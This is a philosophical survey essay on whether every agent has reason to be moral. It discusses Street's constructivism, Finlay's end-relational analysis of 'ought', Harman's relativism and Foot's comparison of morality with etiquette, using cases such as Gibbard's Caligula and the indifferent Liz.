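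The other standards Street finds in valuing are equally undemanding. For example, someone who values everything of a certain kind is committed to valuing each thing of that kind. Walden describes her standards as essentially the laws of logic plus the principle about necessary means. A person could satisfy them while valuing almost anything, which is why Street thinks no moral conclusion follows from valuing as such. If human beings have many reasons in common, that is because they happen to share a nature and similar circumstances.

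### Caligula's reasons

The standard test case is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, which Hopster credits to Allan Gibbard. This Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He knows what torture does to its victims and can imagine it vividly. He objects to his own pain because it is his, so he isn't committed to objecting to anyone else's. His values also commit him to the necessary means, such as having a dungeon built if he needs one. Nothing else he values counts against his judgement, so it withstands scrutiny and is correct on Street's theory.

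Humean constructivism implies that Caligula, like Liz, has no reason to refrain from torture. It also implies that he has a conclusive reason to torture, a problem that Liz's case did not raise. Gibbard denies that Caligula has any reason to torture, and Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary thought about reasons supports this denial.

*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on Street's article of the same name, summarises her replies. The first is that hardly any actual human being could meet the conditions, because Caligula's values and beliefs have to be in perfect harmony. Real people who enjoy cruelty usually care about other things as well, and some of these may count against it. Street's theory may therefore give most real sadists a reason to stop. But the too-few-reasons objection concerns every possible agent, and Street accepts that Caligula is possible.

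She also argues that if we imagined Caligula in full detail, it would seem less counterintuitive that he has reason to torture. We tend to picture a cruel man who still has ordinary human attachments, and a being without them would be much more alien. There is some evidence that this strangeness affects people's judgements. Hopster cites a 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues, in which subjects gave more relativist answers about morality when the people in question came from more distant cultures, and eventually from outer space. So our confidence about Caligula may partly reflect our knowledge of human beings. But an objectivist thinks that a fuller picture of Caligula's mind leaves out the source of his reason not to torture, which is what happens to his victims. They suffer just as much if their torturer is an alien.

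Street's remaining replies concern other people's reasons. Caligula's reasons are not ours, so we can condemn him and do whatever is necessary to stop him. This answers the worry that a constructivist would have to tolerate him. But Gibbard's complaint was about Caligula's own reasons, and Street still has to say that Caligula would be making a mistake if he let his prisoners go. Her replies may explain some of our discomfort with this conclusion without removing it.

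Hopster tries to make this consequence easier to accept by offering constructivists a different account of objectivity. On this account, a moral judgement is more objective the more varied the standpoints from which it follows. "Torture is wrong" could then be highly objective, since it follows from nearly every human standpoint, even though it depends on people's attitudes. Hopster also suggests that the most bizarre coherent agents should not count as moral agents. Like Schroeder's restriction of moral reasons to moral agents, this suggestion gives Caligula no reason to spare anyone.

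### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Caligula is one of several coherent eccentrics in Street's work. Others devote themselves to counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. She also uses such characters, as *moral lottery* (2011) mentions, in arguing that evolution poses a problem for realism. She discusses one of them, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, in enough detail to test her claim that eccentrics seem more reasonable when we imagine them fully.

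*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by Chappell, reports that Street distinguishes two versions of this man. In one, he stops being indifferent when Tuesday arrives. From Wednesday to Monday he schedules agonising operations for Tuesdays to avoid lesser pain on other days, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel them. He is then almost like two people at war, and what seems wrong may be how one treats the other.

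In the second version, he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and supposes that a strange evolutionary history has made his psychology change in regular cycles. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. Since he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, it no longer seems irrational for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

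Chappell objects that Indy does not really care about the day. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it was Tuesday. His preference is for having pain when it won't make him suffer, which is perfectly ordinary. To test indifference to Tuesdays, Chappell thinks we need a man whose experience of pain is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. He offers this man a choice:

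- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it will also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good reply to Street's use of imagination, because filling in the details made Indy more reasonable only by removing the preference in question. It does not refute constructivism, since Street could say that a man who coherently prefers Tuesday has reason to choose it. But the deception makes that answer uncomfortable. On Tuesday, the man will be in agony and will judge that he has a reason to stop it. His judgement rests on the false belief that it is Wednesday, so a constructivist seems forced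 to call it mistaken. She could avoid this by counting his aversion to the pain as a value in its own right, but then his values would conflict and she would need a way to decide between them.

### People whose judgements conflict

Ordinary people's values often conflict. *Applications in Metaethics* gives the example of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chilli in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts.

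Suppose that anyone who judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end has conclusive reason to take the necessary means. Then Beth has conclusive reason both to eat the chilli and not to eat it, which is a contradiction. There would be no contradiction if her judgements gave her only some reason on each side, but the theory must also include an account of what she has most reason to do.

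Street resolves the conflict in favour of the deeper judgement. A judgement is deeper the more strongly the person holds it and the closer it is to the centre of her web of judgements about reasons. Beth presumably cares more deeply about staying alive than about lunch, so she should leave the chilli.

The verdict is sensible, but according to the notes it does not follow from what it is to value something. Someone might instead resolve conflicts by favouring the judgement she has thought about most carefully, or the one she would be least likely to regret. Street answers that the question is about Beth's reasons, and that in an important sense we should identify Beth with her strongest and most central values. The reply in the notes is that this too is a substantive view about what determines a person's reasons, and that Street will also need rules for conflicts among three or more judgements,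 and for conflicts between someone's judgements and her judgements about those judgements.

The rule also weakens Street's first reply about Caligula. Real sadists are rarely coherent, but becoming coherent would not necessarily make them kind. Suppose a prison guard loves tormenting prisoners and also believes, without much conviction, that he ought to be gentle. If his cruelty is stronger than this belief and more central to his life, the belief fails scrutiny. Such a person is much easier to imagine than Caligula, and nothing about him is alien.

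### Whether taking the means already requires morality

Kantian constructivists agree with Street that reasons depend on an agent's standpoint, but they think some moral judgements are correct from every standpoint. If they are right, a coherent Caligula is impossible. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who accepts the principle about taking means has already accepted requirements about which ends to have, because the principle depends on them. If a person's ends were whatever she wanted most at each moment, she could never fail to take the means to them, since giving up would show only that she now wanted something else more. For the principle to require anything of her, she must regard her end as worth pursuing even when she is tempted to abandon it.

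Street can accept much of this. She bases reasons on valuing partly because valuing is more than wanting. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome already regards the trip as worth making. But Caligula has the same attitude to torture. He can persist with it when he is tired, and criticise himself for laziness if he lets a victim off. So he can accept a non-moral requirement that governs his ends.

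Korsgaard therefore needs a further argument that anyone who values their own ends must value humanity, in themselves and in others. Markovits's version of this argument had a problem with the step from one's own importance to everyone's, and Caligula can resist the same step.

Walden doubts that the argument, even if it succeeded, would settle many particular questions. It is unclear, for example, whether a requirement never to treat people merely as means would give someone an overriding reason to break one man's arm to save fifty others from death. This is less of a problem for Caligula, because almost any version of the requirement would forbid what he does.

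Street does think that constructivism itself follows from every standpoint. She needs this claim to answer the charge that her theory defeats itself. A realist such as Ronald Dworkin might judge that he has a reason not to torture, and that he would have it whatever his other judgements implied. If that judgement withstood scrutiny, constructivism would seem to make realism correct for him. Street answers that the judgement could not withstand scrutiny, because anyone who thought about how evolution shaped human values would have conclusive reason to reject realism.

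Guardo argues that Street cannot consistently claim this, because she also thinks that reasons for belief depend on the believer's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who does not judge scientific hypotheses by how simple, clear or explanatory they are. Street's argument relies on those standards, so it fails from Shannon's standpoint. Guardo does not think this is a serious problem, because actual realists accept those standards. But if Guardo is right, a thoroughgoing Humean constructivist cannot point to any judgement about reasons that holds from every possible standpoint.

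### Between pure reason and personal values

Street and Korsgaard both assume that reasons come either from practical reason as such or from a person's particular values. Walden thinks they overlook features of human psychology that lie between these two. He compares these features to grammar. Someone who asks for a cup of tea in English has an aim of her own and meets whatever conditions apply to all languages. English grammar is neither an aim of hers nor a condition on all languages. It could have been different, but she cannot change it at will, and it shapes what she says without determining it.

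Social norms can shape action in a similar way. Suppose that Igor values his honour and lives in a society with a code of honour, and someone insults him. He seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. Street's principle about necessary means does not imply that he has this reason, because a duel isn't strictly necessary. Igor could persuade his neighbours that honour has nothing to do with vengeance, or find a clever way to humiliate the man. Street counts a judgement as correct unless scrutiny shows it to be mistaken, so it would be correct for Igor to judge that he has a reason to issue the challenge, and equally correct to judge that he doesn't.

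Walden answers that Igor has absorbed a code that determines which options he takes seriously. Speeches and elaborate tricks are not among them, so the challenge is necessary relative to the choice he faces. People's bodies limit their options even more deeply. Because Igor has arms, when he wants tea he considers only how to get the cup to his mouth. He doesn't start with every logically possible way of getting tea and then rule out teleportation.

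A Humean could also follow Schroeder in dropping the requirement that the means be necessary, since a duel may well be Igor's best chance of keeping his honour. Walden rejects a calculation of this kind because it would require Igor to have detailed attitudes to bizarre alternatives. That may be a fair objection to calculating exactly how strong Igor's reason is, but it is less convincing as an objection to his having some reason, which requires only that the duel would help.

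The more important question is whether Walden's idea yields moral reasons. Someone with an ordinary upbringing sees a wallet on a café table as another person's property, and stealing it doesn't occur to her as an option. Walden infers that she has no reason to steal it, even if none of her particular values count against theft. Similarly, keeping a promise may be her default, so she needs a reason to break it. These effects don't depend on her wanting to be moral, so they go beyond what Street can offer.

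They also have clear limits, most of which Walden points out. A strong enough desire for cash can make stealing an option again, and a professional burglar can train himself out of his upbringing altogether. Moral requirements will vary from one society to another. Walden hopes that a moral code, unlike mere custom, is open to criticism, but he accepts that a racist ideology could get its authority from someone's upbringing in the same way. If Caligula never absorbed a moral code, his upbringing gives him no reason to stop.

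Some other Humean constructivists look for shared reasons in what it is to evaluate things as a social being. They accept that these reasons would not bind every possible agent, but think they would bind everyone who lives and evaluates with others, which is far more people than any single society's code covers. This might even include Caligula, who depends on guards and courtiers and has to give them reasons they can recognise. But he could treat these people as partners and still regard his prisoners as amusements. The argument would have to show that evaluating things with some people commits a person to giving weight to the suffering of others whose opinion he never needs.

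## Moral "ought" as relative to an end

On Street's theory, nothing that a perfectly coherent Caligula values counts against torture, so it isn't true that he ought to refrain. Stephen Finlay thinks it can still be true that Caligula ought to refrain. On Finlay's end-relational semantics, sentences with "ought" always compare how well different acts would bring about some end, and the person who ought to act need not have that end.

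### "Good", "ought" and "reason"

Finlay (2009), in *Oughts and Ends*, starts with sentences like "It ought to rain tomorrow," which has nothing to do with advice or morality and means roughly that rain is more likely than no rain. He argues that "ought" has the same meaning in advice, where it comes with an "in order that" phrase that speakers often leave out. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" also compares probabilities, supposing that Max does evade arrest.

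Related words seem to work in the same way. "In order to earn money, you must have a job" means that, given your circumstances, you have a job in every possible situation in which you earn money. An ordinary word for necessity gives practical guidance here simply because it follows "in order to". Finlay sees no need for a second, normative meaning of "must", and he thinks the same is true of "ought".

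Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) extends the theory to other words. Gregory's review of *Confusion of Tongues* (2015) summarises the main analyses, which run roughly as follows:

- **Good.** Something is good relative to an end if it makes that end more probable.
- **Ought.** Someone ought to do an act, relative to an end, if she is more likely to have done it than any alternative, given that the end comes about.
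- **Reason.** A fact is a reason for someone to do an act, relative to an end, if it explains why doing the act would be good relative to that end.

An "end" here is any possible outcome, whether or not anybody is aiming at it.

The analysis of "ought" may look backwards. What Max ought to do should depend on how likely each act is to succeed, not on how likely he is to choose it. Finlay therefore ignores people's tendencies to choose one option over another and treats all the options as equally likely at the start. Bayes' theorem shows why this solves the problem:

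P(act | end) = P(end | act) × P(act) / P(end)

If P(act) is the same for every option, the act that is most likely given the end is also the act that makes the end most likely. So on this analysis, people ought, relative to an end, to do whatever makes that end most likely.

### Max's three options

Suppose that the police want to arrest Max for something he didn't do. He has three options, which give two different ends the following chances:

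| Option | Max evades arrest | Max clears his name |
|---|---|---|
| Mingle with the crowd | 90% | 5% |
| Slip out of the back door | 45% | 10% |
| Stay and talk to the police | 15% | 60% |

"Max ought to mingle with the crowd" is true relative to the end of evading arrest. If his three options are equally likely at the start, then given that he evades arrest, the probability is 60 per cent that he mingled with the crowd, 30 per cent that he slipped out and 10 per cent that he stayed. The same sentence is false relative to the end of clearing his name, and "Max ought to stay and talk to the police" is true. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different ends.

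Max can also have a reason to do something other than what he ought to do. If he would otherwise have stayed, slipping out raises his chance of evading arrest from 15 to 45 per cent. The fact that the back door is unlocked helps explain this increase, so it is a reason to slip out, even though mingling with the crowd would be better. This part of the theory faces the problem raised by Debbie's three buttons, because an act can make an end more likely only in comparison with some alternative. The problem affects the analysis of "ought" less, since that analysis compares the options with one another.

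Shooting himself might be the surest way for Max to evade arrest, but nobody would say that he ought to do this in order to evade arrest. Finlay answers that speakers usually have a more specific end in mind, such as evading arrest unharmed, or that they leave such drastic options out of the comparison.

### A reason for Liz, whatever she wants

Philosophers often put this kind of advice in terms of what someone wants, as in "If Max wants to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd." Taken literally, such advice seems to imply that a man who wants to poison his children ought to buy the poison. Finlay avoids this result because on his theory the "ought" depends on an end, not on whether anyone wants it. It can be true that Max ought to mingle with the crowd to evade arrest even if he doesn't want to evade it.

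The theory can therefore answer the too-few-reasons objection without finding a desire that everyone shares. "Liz ought not to torture the child" might be short for "In order that innocent people not suffer, Liz ought not to torture the child". Refraining makes this end more likely than torture does, so the sentence is true. The pain that torture would cause explains why refraining would be good relative to the same end, so that pain is a reason for Liz to refrain. Both claims are true even though Liz is indifferent to the child.

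Finlay thus rejects claim 1, that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it promotes some desire of hers. In *The Reasons that Matter* (2006), he concludes, against Williams, that people can have reasons unconnected to their own motives. Unlike Schroeder, Finlay doesn't have to explain Liz's reason by a remote chance of getting coffee.

But the theory also gives Liz reasons to torture. If torturing the child is the best way to satisfy her curiosity, she ought to do it relative to that end. Russell Blackford's review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of Saddam Hussein. If he told his military planners in the 1980s that they ought to use chemical weapons on the Kurds, he may have said something true.

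Finlay can reply that accepting such a truth does not mean approving of anything. Someone can judge that a murderer ought to use poison in order to avoid detection without approving of murder. This makes the verdict about Saddam less shocking, but Finlay then has to explain what people are doing when they say that Liz ought not to torture children, since they are not just reporting which acts would serve an end.

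### Why moral claims sound unconditional

A speaker who tells Max that he ought to mingle with the crowd will probably withdraw the advice if she learns that he doesn't intend to evade arrest. Someone who tells Grover that he ought to brush his teeth more often may insist on it even after learning that Grover doesn't care about his health. Moral claims are like the advice to Grover, so if they are relative to an end, Finlay has to explain how hearers know which end a speaker has in mind and why she presses the claim on people who don't share that end.

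His explanation, like Schroeder's account of very weak reasons, relies on Grice's work on conversation. Hearers can often identify an unstated end from the context, perhaps because someone has just mentioned it or because the speaker is advising them about their own plans. Otherwise, they assume it is an end everyone present urgently cares about. A speaker who leaves the end out therefore talks as if her audience shared it.

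If the audience obviously doesn't share the end, the speaker is demanding that they share it. Finlay compares this with saying "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" to someone who has just belched. The sentence is false as a description, but it shows how the speaker wants people to behave. "You ought not to torture" can express a demand in the same way, although on Finlay's theory it is also true. It sounds unconditional because of how the speaker uses it, not because "ought" has a special moral meaning.

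The explanation is less natural for claims about what matters for its own sake. If "People ought not to make the innocent suffer" is relative to the end that people not make the innocent suffer, it is a tautology. Finlay accepts this and points out that tautologies such as "A fact is a fact" can be useful in conversation. In the book he also takes "good for its own sake" literally, to mean good for bringing itself about, which makes everything good for its own sake. According to Gregory, Finlay's defence is that this is so trivial that people say it only to pressure others to change their goals. He also observes that English speakers never call anything "bad for its own sake", as one would expect if nothing makes itself less likely.

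Even so, a person who says that suffering is bad in itself usually takes this to justify her demand that others prevent it. A tautology cannot justify a demand, so Finlay has to say that she is only repeating the demand.

Gregory's main objection is that an account of conversation leaves out private thought. Someone who thinks hard and changes her mind about how she ought to live will probably start to live differently, even if she never tells anyone. Finlay replies in the book that thought can have effects like those of conversation, since people can think sarcastically, but Gregory doubts that this explains how thinking about what we ought to do settles what we do.

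Finlay gives a better answer in a later work, *Defining Normativity* (2019), where he discusses Parfit's example of someone in a burning hotel who can escape only by jumping from a window and concludes that he ought to jump. Because this person already wants to live, the judgement that jumping will save him is enough to settle what he does. Finlay now holds that a judgement about an end has this special practical character when the person making it wants the end. On this account, the force of moral judgements comes partly from the thinker's own motivation, whether or not she makes demands on anyone.

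### Whether people with different ends disagree

Suppose Frank is felling a tree towards his neighbour's house in revenge for the poisoning of his dog. Dora tells him he ought to stop, and he replies that he ought to carry on. Dora's claim is true relative to the end of protecting the house, and Frank's is true relative to the end of revenge. If both claims are true, it is unclear what they disagree about. *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion* raises the same problem about a progressive and a conservative who disagree over abortion. Many philosophers think this problem refutes theories on which moral words refer to different things when different people use them.

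In *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, Finlay (2014) replies that people can disagree without contradicting each other. He imagines a kidnapper who makes Angie choose one of two six-chambered revolvers, aim it at her own head and pull the trigger once. The left gun holds one bullet and the right gun holds three, so her chance of surviving is 5/6 with the left and 1/2 with the right. She concludes that she ought to use the left gun.

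Another captive, Bertie, knows that five people have already fired the left gun and survived, and that nobody has spun the cylinder between turns. The bullet must be in the last chamber. Given what he knows, Angie's chance of surviving is 0 with the left gun and still 1/2 with the right, so he whispers that she ought to use the right gun. Angie's and Bertie's claims are each true relative to the speaker's own information, yet Bertie still seems to disagree with Angie.

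Finlay locates the disagreement in their preferences. Both want Angie to survive, so her claim expresses a preference for using the left gun and his a preference for the right. Dora and Frank also have conflicting preferences about whether he stops. The same account explains how people with different moral standards can agree that someone ought to help a stranger, since they all favour her helping.

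The example shows that people can disagree without making contradictory claims. But Angie would want to follow Bertie's advice, because his fuller information serves an end she already has. Frank has no similar grounds for deferring to Dora. Many people believe that one side in a moral dispute must be mistaken. Finlay can explain why Frank and Dora are in conflict, but not why one of them must be mistaken.

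Other philosophers who think that moral words vary in this way say that such disputes are about how to use the word "ought". In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, Finlay (2017) argues that this misidentifies what they are about. Suppose Jeremy tells one friend that people ought not to tell the truth to maniacs with axes, and Immanuel tells another friend that they ought to. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree about what to do when facing a maniac, even if neither cares how the other talks.

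A further difficulty is that people often respond to moral claims by saying "That's false", which would be an odd response to a preference. If two people are deciding where to eat and one says "I like Mexican", the other cannot sensibly reply "That's false, I like Thai". Finlay suggests that people say "That's false" in moral disputes because they do not notice that "ought" is relative to an end, and so assume they are arguing about a single claim. Often they are, because many disputes are about how to achieve a shared end, and it can be hard to tell these from disputes between people with different ends.

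Sarkissian and colleagues' findings about distant cultures support Finlay, as does a 2016 study by Justin Khoo and Josh Knobe, which he also cites. Many people in that study thought two speakers with different moral standards disagreed, but were reluctant to call either one wrong. This counts against the view that all moral disagreement is about the truth of a single claim.

One problem with the suggestion, which Blackford points out, is that it implies most people are radically mistaken about what their moral claims mean, because on reflection they take them to be true absolutely. Unlike Mackie, Finlay denies that this mistake makes the claims themselves false. But the mistake also fits awkwardly with his account of moral demands, which requires hearers to realise that a speaker has left out an end. He replies that hearers need only an intuitive grasp of what "ought" means, not a theory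 of it.

### An "ought" relative to no end

Someone whose ends conflict may want to know what she ought to do, all things considered. In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay argues that she can often settle this by appealing to a further end. For example, if Max is torn between staying free and doing his duty, he might consider which choice he would regret less.

A harder case is Cepheus, who has only two ends, saving his kingdom and saving his daughter, and must sacrifice one. He seems able to ask which he ought to choose, but he has no third end for that "ought" to be relative to. Finlay concludes that Cepheus has no intelligible normative question to ask and can only decide what to do. Finlay adds that any theory has to allow for such decisions, since a person with two equally good options must pick one without first discovering which she ought to pick.

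But Cepheus's choice does not seem like picking between two identical tins of soup, because he may fear choosing wrongly. The same difficulty arises with Liz. People can agree that she ought to refrain relative to protecting the child, and that she ought to torture relative to satisfying her curiosity, and still ask which end she ought to pursue. On Finlay's theory, any answer will be relative to some end. An objectivist such as Parfit thinks this question matters most in ethics and has an answer that does not depend on choosing an end.

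### From the meaning of "ought" to a reduction

Finlay also wants to show that facts about what people ought to do are facts about probabilities, and therefore ordinary natural facts. This does not follow from his semantics alone. He acknowledges that the analysis would be circular if "probable" itself meant something like "what one ought to believe".

It must also be possible to specify the ends without using normative terms. An opponent could accept that "ought" is always relative to an end, but say that in moral uses the unstated end is that people achieve what is truly worthwhile, or that it is the end the speakers ought to have. Moral sentences would then have the structure Finlay describes, but he would not have explained them in wholly non-normative terms. Even a complete analysis of the words would support a conclusion about the facts only if the meanings of words are a good guide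 to the facts.

Finlay calls *Defining Normativity* partly a "mea culpa", and cites Janice Dowell and Nick Laskowski as critics who doubted that he had analysed normativity. He admits that he had moved directly from analyses of "good" and "reason" to the claim that he had analysed normativity. He now separates three things that he had sometimes conflated: an ordinary fact, such as that it is raining; that fact's being a reason to open an umbrella; and normativity itself, which being a reason has in common with being good and with what people ought to do.

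He also accepts Dan Fogal's point that words with several closely related meanings are common in ordinary language. This weakens one of the main arguments for the theory. If such words are common, a rival theory can give "ought" one meaning in weather forecasts and another in moral advice without this being a serious fault.

### Whether Liz's reason matters to her

Someone who does not care about winning at chess can agree that a move is good but have no interest in making it. Philosophers call this kind of normativity formal, and contrast it with the robust kind they usually think morality has. Finlay argues that formal and robust judgements are both about what serves an end or conforms to a rule, and that a judgement is robust because the person making it wants the end or accepts the rule. On this view, a committed mafioso's judgements about his duties to the family are robust, while a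 person who cares nothing for morality makes only formal judgements about it.

This means that a reason can have force for some people and not for others. Finlay says that there were exceptionally good reasons for Hitler not to commit genocide, but that these reasons might be normative relative to us and not to him. *The Reasons that Matter* similarly concludes that a reason is important for an agent only if it is connected to her own motivation. So Liz has a reason not to torture the child, but it is not important for her.

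Objectors can reply that they cared about more than whether the word "reason" applies to Liz. They thought the child's pain should matter to her whatever she wants, and Finlay's theory does not imply this. If claim 3 means that every agent has a reason of this more important kind, Finlay has to reject it, as Street does. He and Street agree that nothing Liz cares about counts against torture, and differ mainly over whether the child's pain is still a reason for her.

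Finlay replies that the complaint may confuse a reason's force for the agent with its force for the people judging her. The people discussing Liz want the child to be safe, so her reason has force for them, and they may wrongly infer that it must have the same force for her. He thinks philosophers often reason this way without noticing that "normative" has changed its meaning. For example, one might argue that normative force depends on an agent's attitudes, that moral requirements do not depend on them, and that moral requirements therefore have no normative force. The argument fails if its first premise is about force for the agent and its conclusion is about force for the person judging.

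This could explain why the objectors are so confident even if they are mistaken. But someone who says that the child's pain matters whatever Liz cares about does not think she is describing only the pain's force for herself. Finlay has to say that she is mistaking her own motivation for a feature of the facts. He believes this, but in the paper he offers it as a possible explanation without trying to prove it.

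## Whether morality must give everyone a reason

Finlay and Street agree that nothing Liz cares about counts against torturing the child. How serious a problem this is for them depends on whether moral rationalism is true, that is, whether a moral requirement always gives the agent a reason to comply. If it is true and Liz has no reason to refrain, torturing the child isn't wrong for her. If it is false, torturing the child can be wrong even though she has no reason to refrain.

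Some philosophers defend a stronger version of moral rationalism. Portmore argues in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism* that morality can require people to do only what they have decisive reason to do, all things considered. He uses this claim against utilitarianism, which he thinks demands too great a sacrifice of people's own projects and interests. The stronger version is harder for a Humean to satisfy, because a desire that gave Liz a weak reason to refrain would be enough for ordinary moral rationalism, but not for Portmore's version if her other reasons outweighed that one.

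### Three conclusions from the same theory

The following four claims cannot all be true:

1. Torturing children is morally wrong for at least some people.
2. If it is wrong for anyone, it is wrong for everyone, whatever they want.
3. An act is wrong for someone only if she has a reason not to do it.
4. Some possible people, such as Liz, have no reason to refrain from torturing children.

The first two claims imply that torture is wrong for Liz. Claim 3, moral rationalism, then implies that she has a reason to refrain, which contradicts claim 4. Objectivists reject claim 4, and so do Humeans such as Schroeder who hope to find a suitable desire in everyone. Those who accept claim 4 have to give up one of the others.

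| | Claim rejected | Conclusion about Liz |
|---|---|---|
| Mackie and Joyce | 1 | Torture is not morally wrong for her, because nothing is morally wrong for anyone |
| Harman | 2 | Torture is wrong for people with certain attitudes, which she lacks |
| Foot in 1972 | 3 | Torture is wrong for her, but she has no reason to refrain |

Mackie found it "queer" that an action could have "to-be-doneness" built into it. Schroeder suggests reading Mackie as an error theorist, who argues that moral claims are systematically false because they imply reasons that hold for everyone, and there are no such reasons. Smith cites Richard Joyce as drawing a similar conclusion from the failure to show that ideal reasoners would all want the same things.

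An error theorist needs claim 3 to be part of what people mean when they call an act wrong. If claim 3 is only a common belief about wrong acts, people could discover that it is false and still truly say that torture is wrong.

In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman defines the moral framework that applies to a person as a set of demands that she has strong reasons to follow. He compares morality with motion, since an object moves only in relation to some background. If people's reasons depend on their attitudes, different people can be subject to different basic moral demands, a view Harman calls normative moral relativism in *What Is Moral Relativism?*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he also holds that a demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or rejects it only out of ignorance.

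Harman can reject Claim 2 and still condemn what Liz does. In a passage from 1975, he says that it sounds odd, and somehow "too weak", to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He accepts that Hitler was evil, that what Hitler did was wrong and that it ought never to have happened. He objects only to what he calls the inner judgement, that it was wrong *of Hitler* to do it, because this implies that Hitler had a reason to act otherwise. Claim 2 is about judgements of this kind.

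Smith objects that Harman's theory exempts too many people from moral obligations. On Smith's reading, the theory implies that only people who share our cooperative intentions have moral obligations, and that those intentions determine what the obligations are. Selfish people powerful enough not to need our cooperation would therefore have none, and neither would people whose moral beliefs differ radically from ours. Smith makes a related complaint about David Gauthier, who tries to derive morality from agreements that benefit everyone involved. On Gauthier's theory, only people with a "translucent" psychology have obligations, roughly those whose willingness to cooperate others can judge by more than guesswork. Smith thinks this wrongly exempts many normal adults.

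Harman could accept this result and say that powerful people can still be evil and that we have reasons to resist them. But the result makes his relativism harder to believe, because the people it exempts are not as strange as Liz or Caligula. A dictator with a loyal army may have no need to cooperate with his victims, yet most people would say that he especially has obligations to them. Foot can agree, because on her view moral requirements apply to the dictator even if he has no reason to comply.

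### Foot's comparison with etiquette

In Finlay's example, a speaker takes back her advice to Max if he doesn't intend to evade arrest, but people don't take back a moral "should" when someone doesn't care about morality. Kant's followers often treat this as a sign that moral requirements have a special authority. Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, points out that people don't take back the "should" of etiquette either. One should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if one thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take back the "should" on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him.

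Hardly anyone believes that such rules give everybody a reason to follow them. So the fact that a requirement applies to people whatever they want does not show that it gives them a reason, and a moral rationalist has to explain what makes morality different.

Foot argues that people who ignore morality need not be irrational, because acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes, which an immoral person need not do. Such a person is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". Being inescapable doesn't set morality apart from etiquette, which also applies to people who don't care about it, since their rude behaviour is still rude. Nor do the usual meanings of "have to" explain why people would simply have to obey morality. When people say that they "have to" do something, they usually mean that someone is forcing them, that they will suffer if they don't, or that they have taken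 on a role, as when a nurse has to make her rounds. Foot suspects that people who call morality inescapable, or say that they have to obey it, are expressing a feeling that strict moral teaching produces, much as someone can feel that he is falling when he isn't.

An objectivist can answer that moral rules differ from rules of etiquette in what they protect, because a child's pain matters in a way that the wording of a reply does not. Foot agrees that, morally speaking, Liz ought to care about suffering. But she thinks this second moral "ought" gives Liz no more reason to care than the first gave her to refrain. The comparison with etiquette therefore defeats one argument for moral rationalism but does not show that it is false that morality gives everyone a reason.

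Critics have often misunderstood Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she never thought that morality was a matter of convention, as etiquette is, and she continued to hold that facts about human life determine its content. She was also only partly a Humean, because she believed that people have reasons to look after their own interests regardless of their desires. She could therefore agree with Parfit that a man who is indifferent to his future agony has a reason to avoid it.

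Foot answered those who feared that her view would undermine morality by saying that people can care about others' good for its own sake, and can act justly because they love truth and liberty. She pointed out that the citizens of Leningrad did not give up during the siege at the thought that only the loyalty they happened to feel stood between them and the German army. This is a good answer to the fear that moral people will stop being moral, but it gives us nothing to say to Liz. Foot had earlier argued that the virtues benefit everyone who has them, and she later abandoned the view discussed here. Voorhoeve reports that in her last book, *Natural Goodness*, she treated acting on moral reasons as part of practical rationality.

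### The argument from blame

Blame provides a better argument for moral rationalism than the wording of moral claims does:

1. If an act is wrong for someone and she does it without an excuse, she is to blame.
2. Someone is to blame for an act only if she had a reason not to do it.
3. So if an act is wrong for someone and she would have no excuse for doing it, she has a reason not to do it.

Suppose Liz tortures someone, and she understands what torture does and nobody is forcing her. If torture is wrong for her, she is to blame for it, and so she had a reason to refrain.

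Parfit defends the second step in passages that Manne (2011) discusses in *Not by Reasons Alone*. He argues that calling people cruel is a much weaker criticism if we have to admit that they have no reason to act differently. We might even have to say that they are doing what they have most reason to do. This last point suggests that blame requires more than a slight reason to act differently. If Liz had a weak reason to refrain and much stronger reasons to continue, we would be blaming her for doing what her reasons supported.

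A Humean might reply that Liz's indifference is itself an excuse. Two cases in Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* make this difficult to accept. One doctor checks everything she can before prescribing a drug, but the patient has an extremely rare allergic reaction. The doctor is not to blame. Indifference does nothing to excuse a second doctor, who knows that the drug will cause a reaction but prescribes it anyway because withholding it would serve nothing she wants.

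If the second step is correct, the indifferent doctor must have had a reason that did not depend on her desires. But someone who agrees with Foot can reply that the doctor had no such reason and is plainly to blame, so blame does not require a reason. The example shows that we can't combine a desire-based theory with both the second step and the view that indifference excuses nobody, but it doesn't show which of the three to give up.

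### Condemning someone who has no reason to change

Bernard Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly and does not care, however long people argue with him. Manne quotes what Williams was willing to say about the man, including that he is ungrateful, sexist, selfish and brutal, and that it would be better if he were nicer to his wife. The only thing Williams refused to say was that the man has a reason to be nicer.

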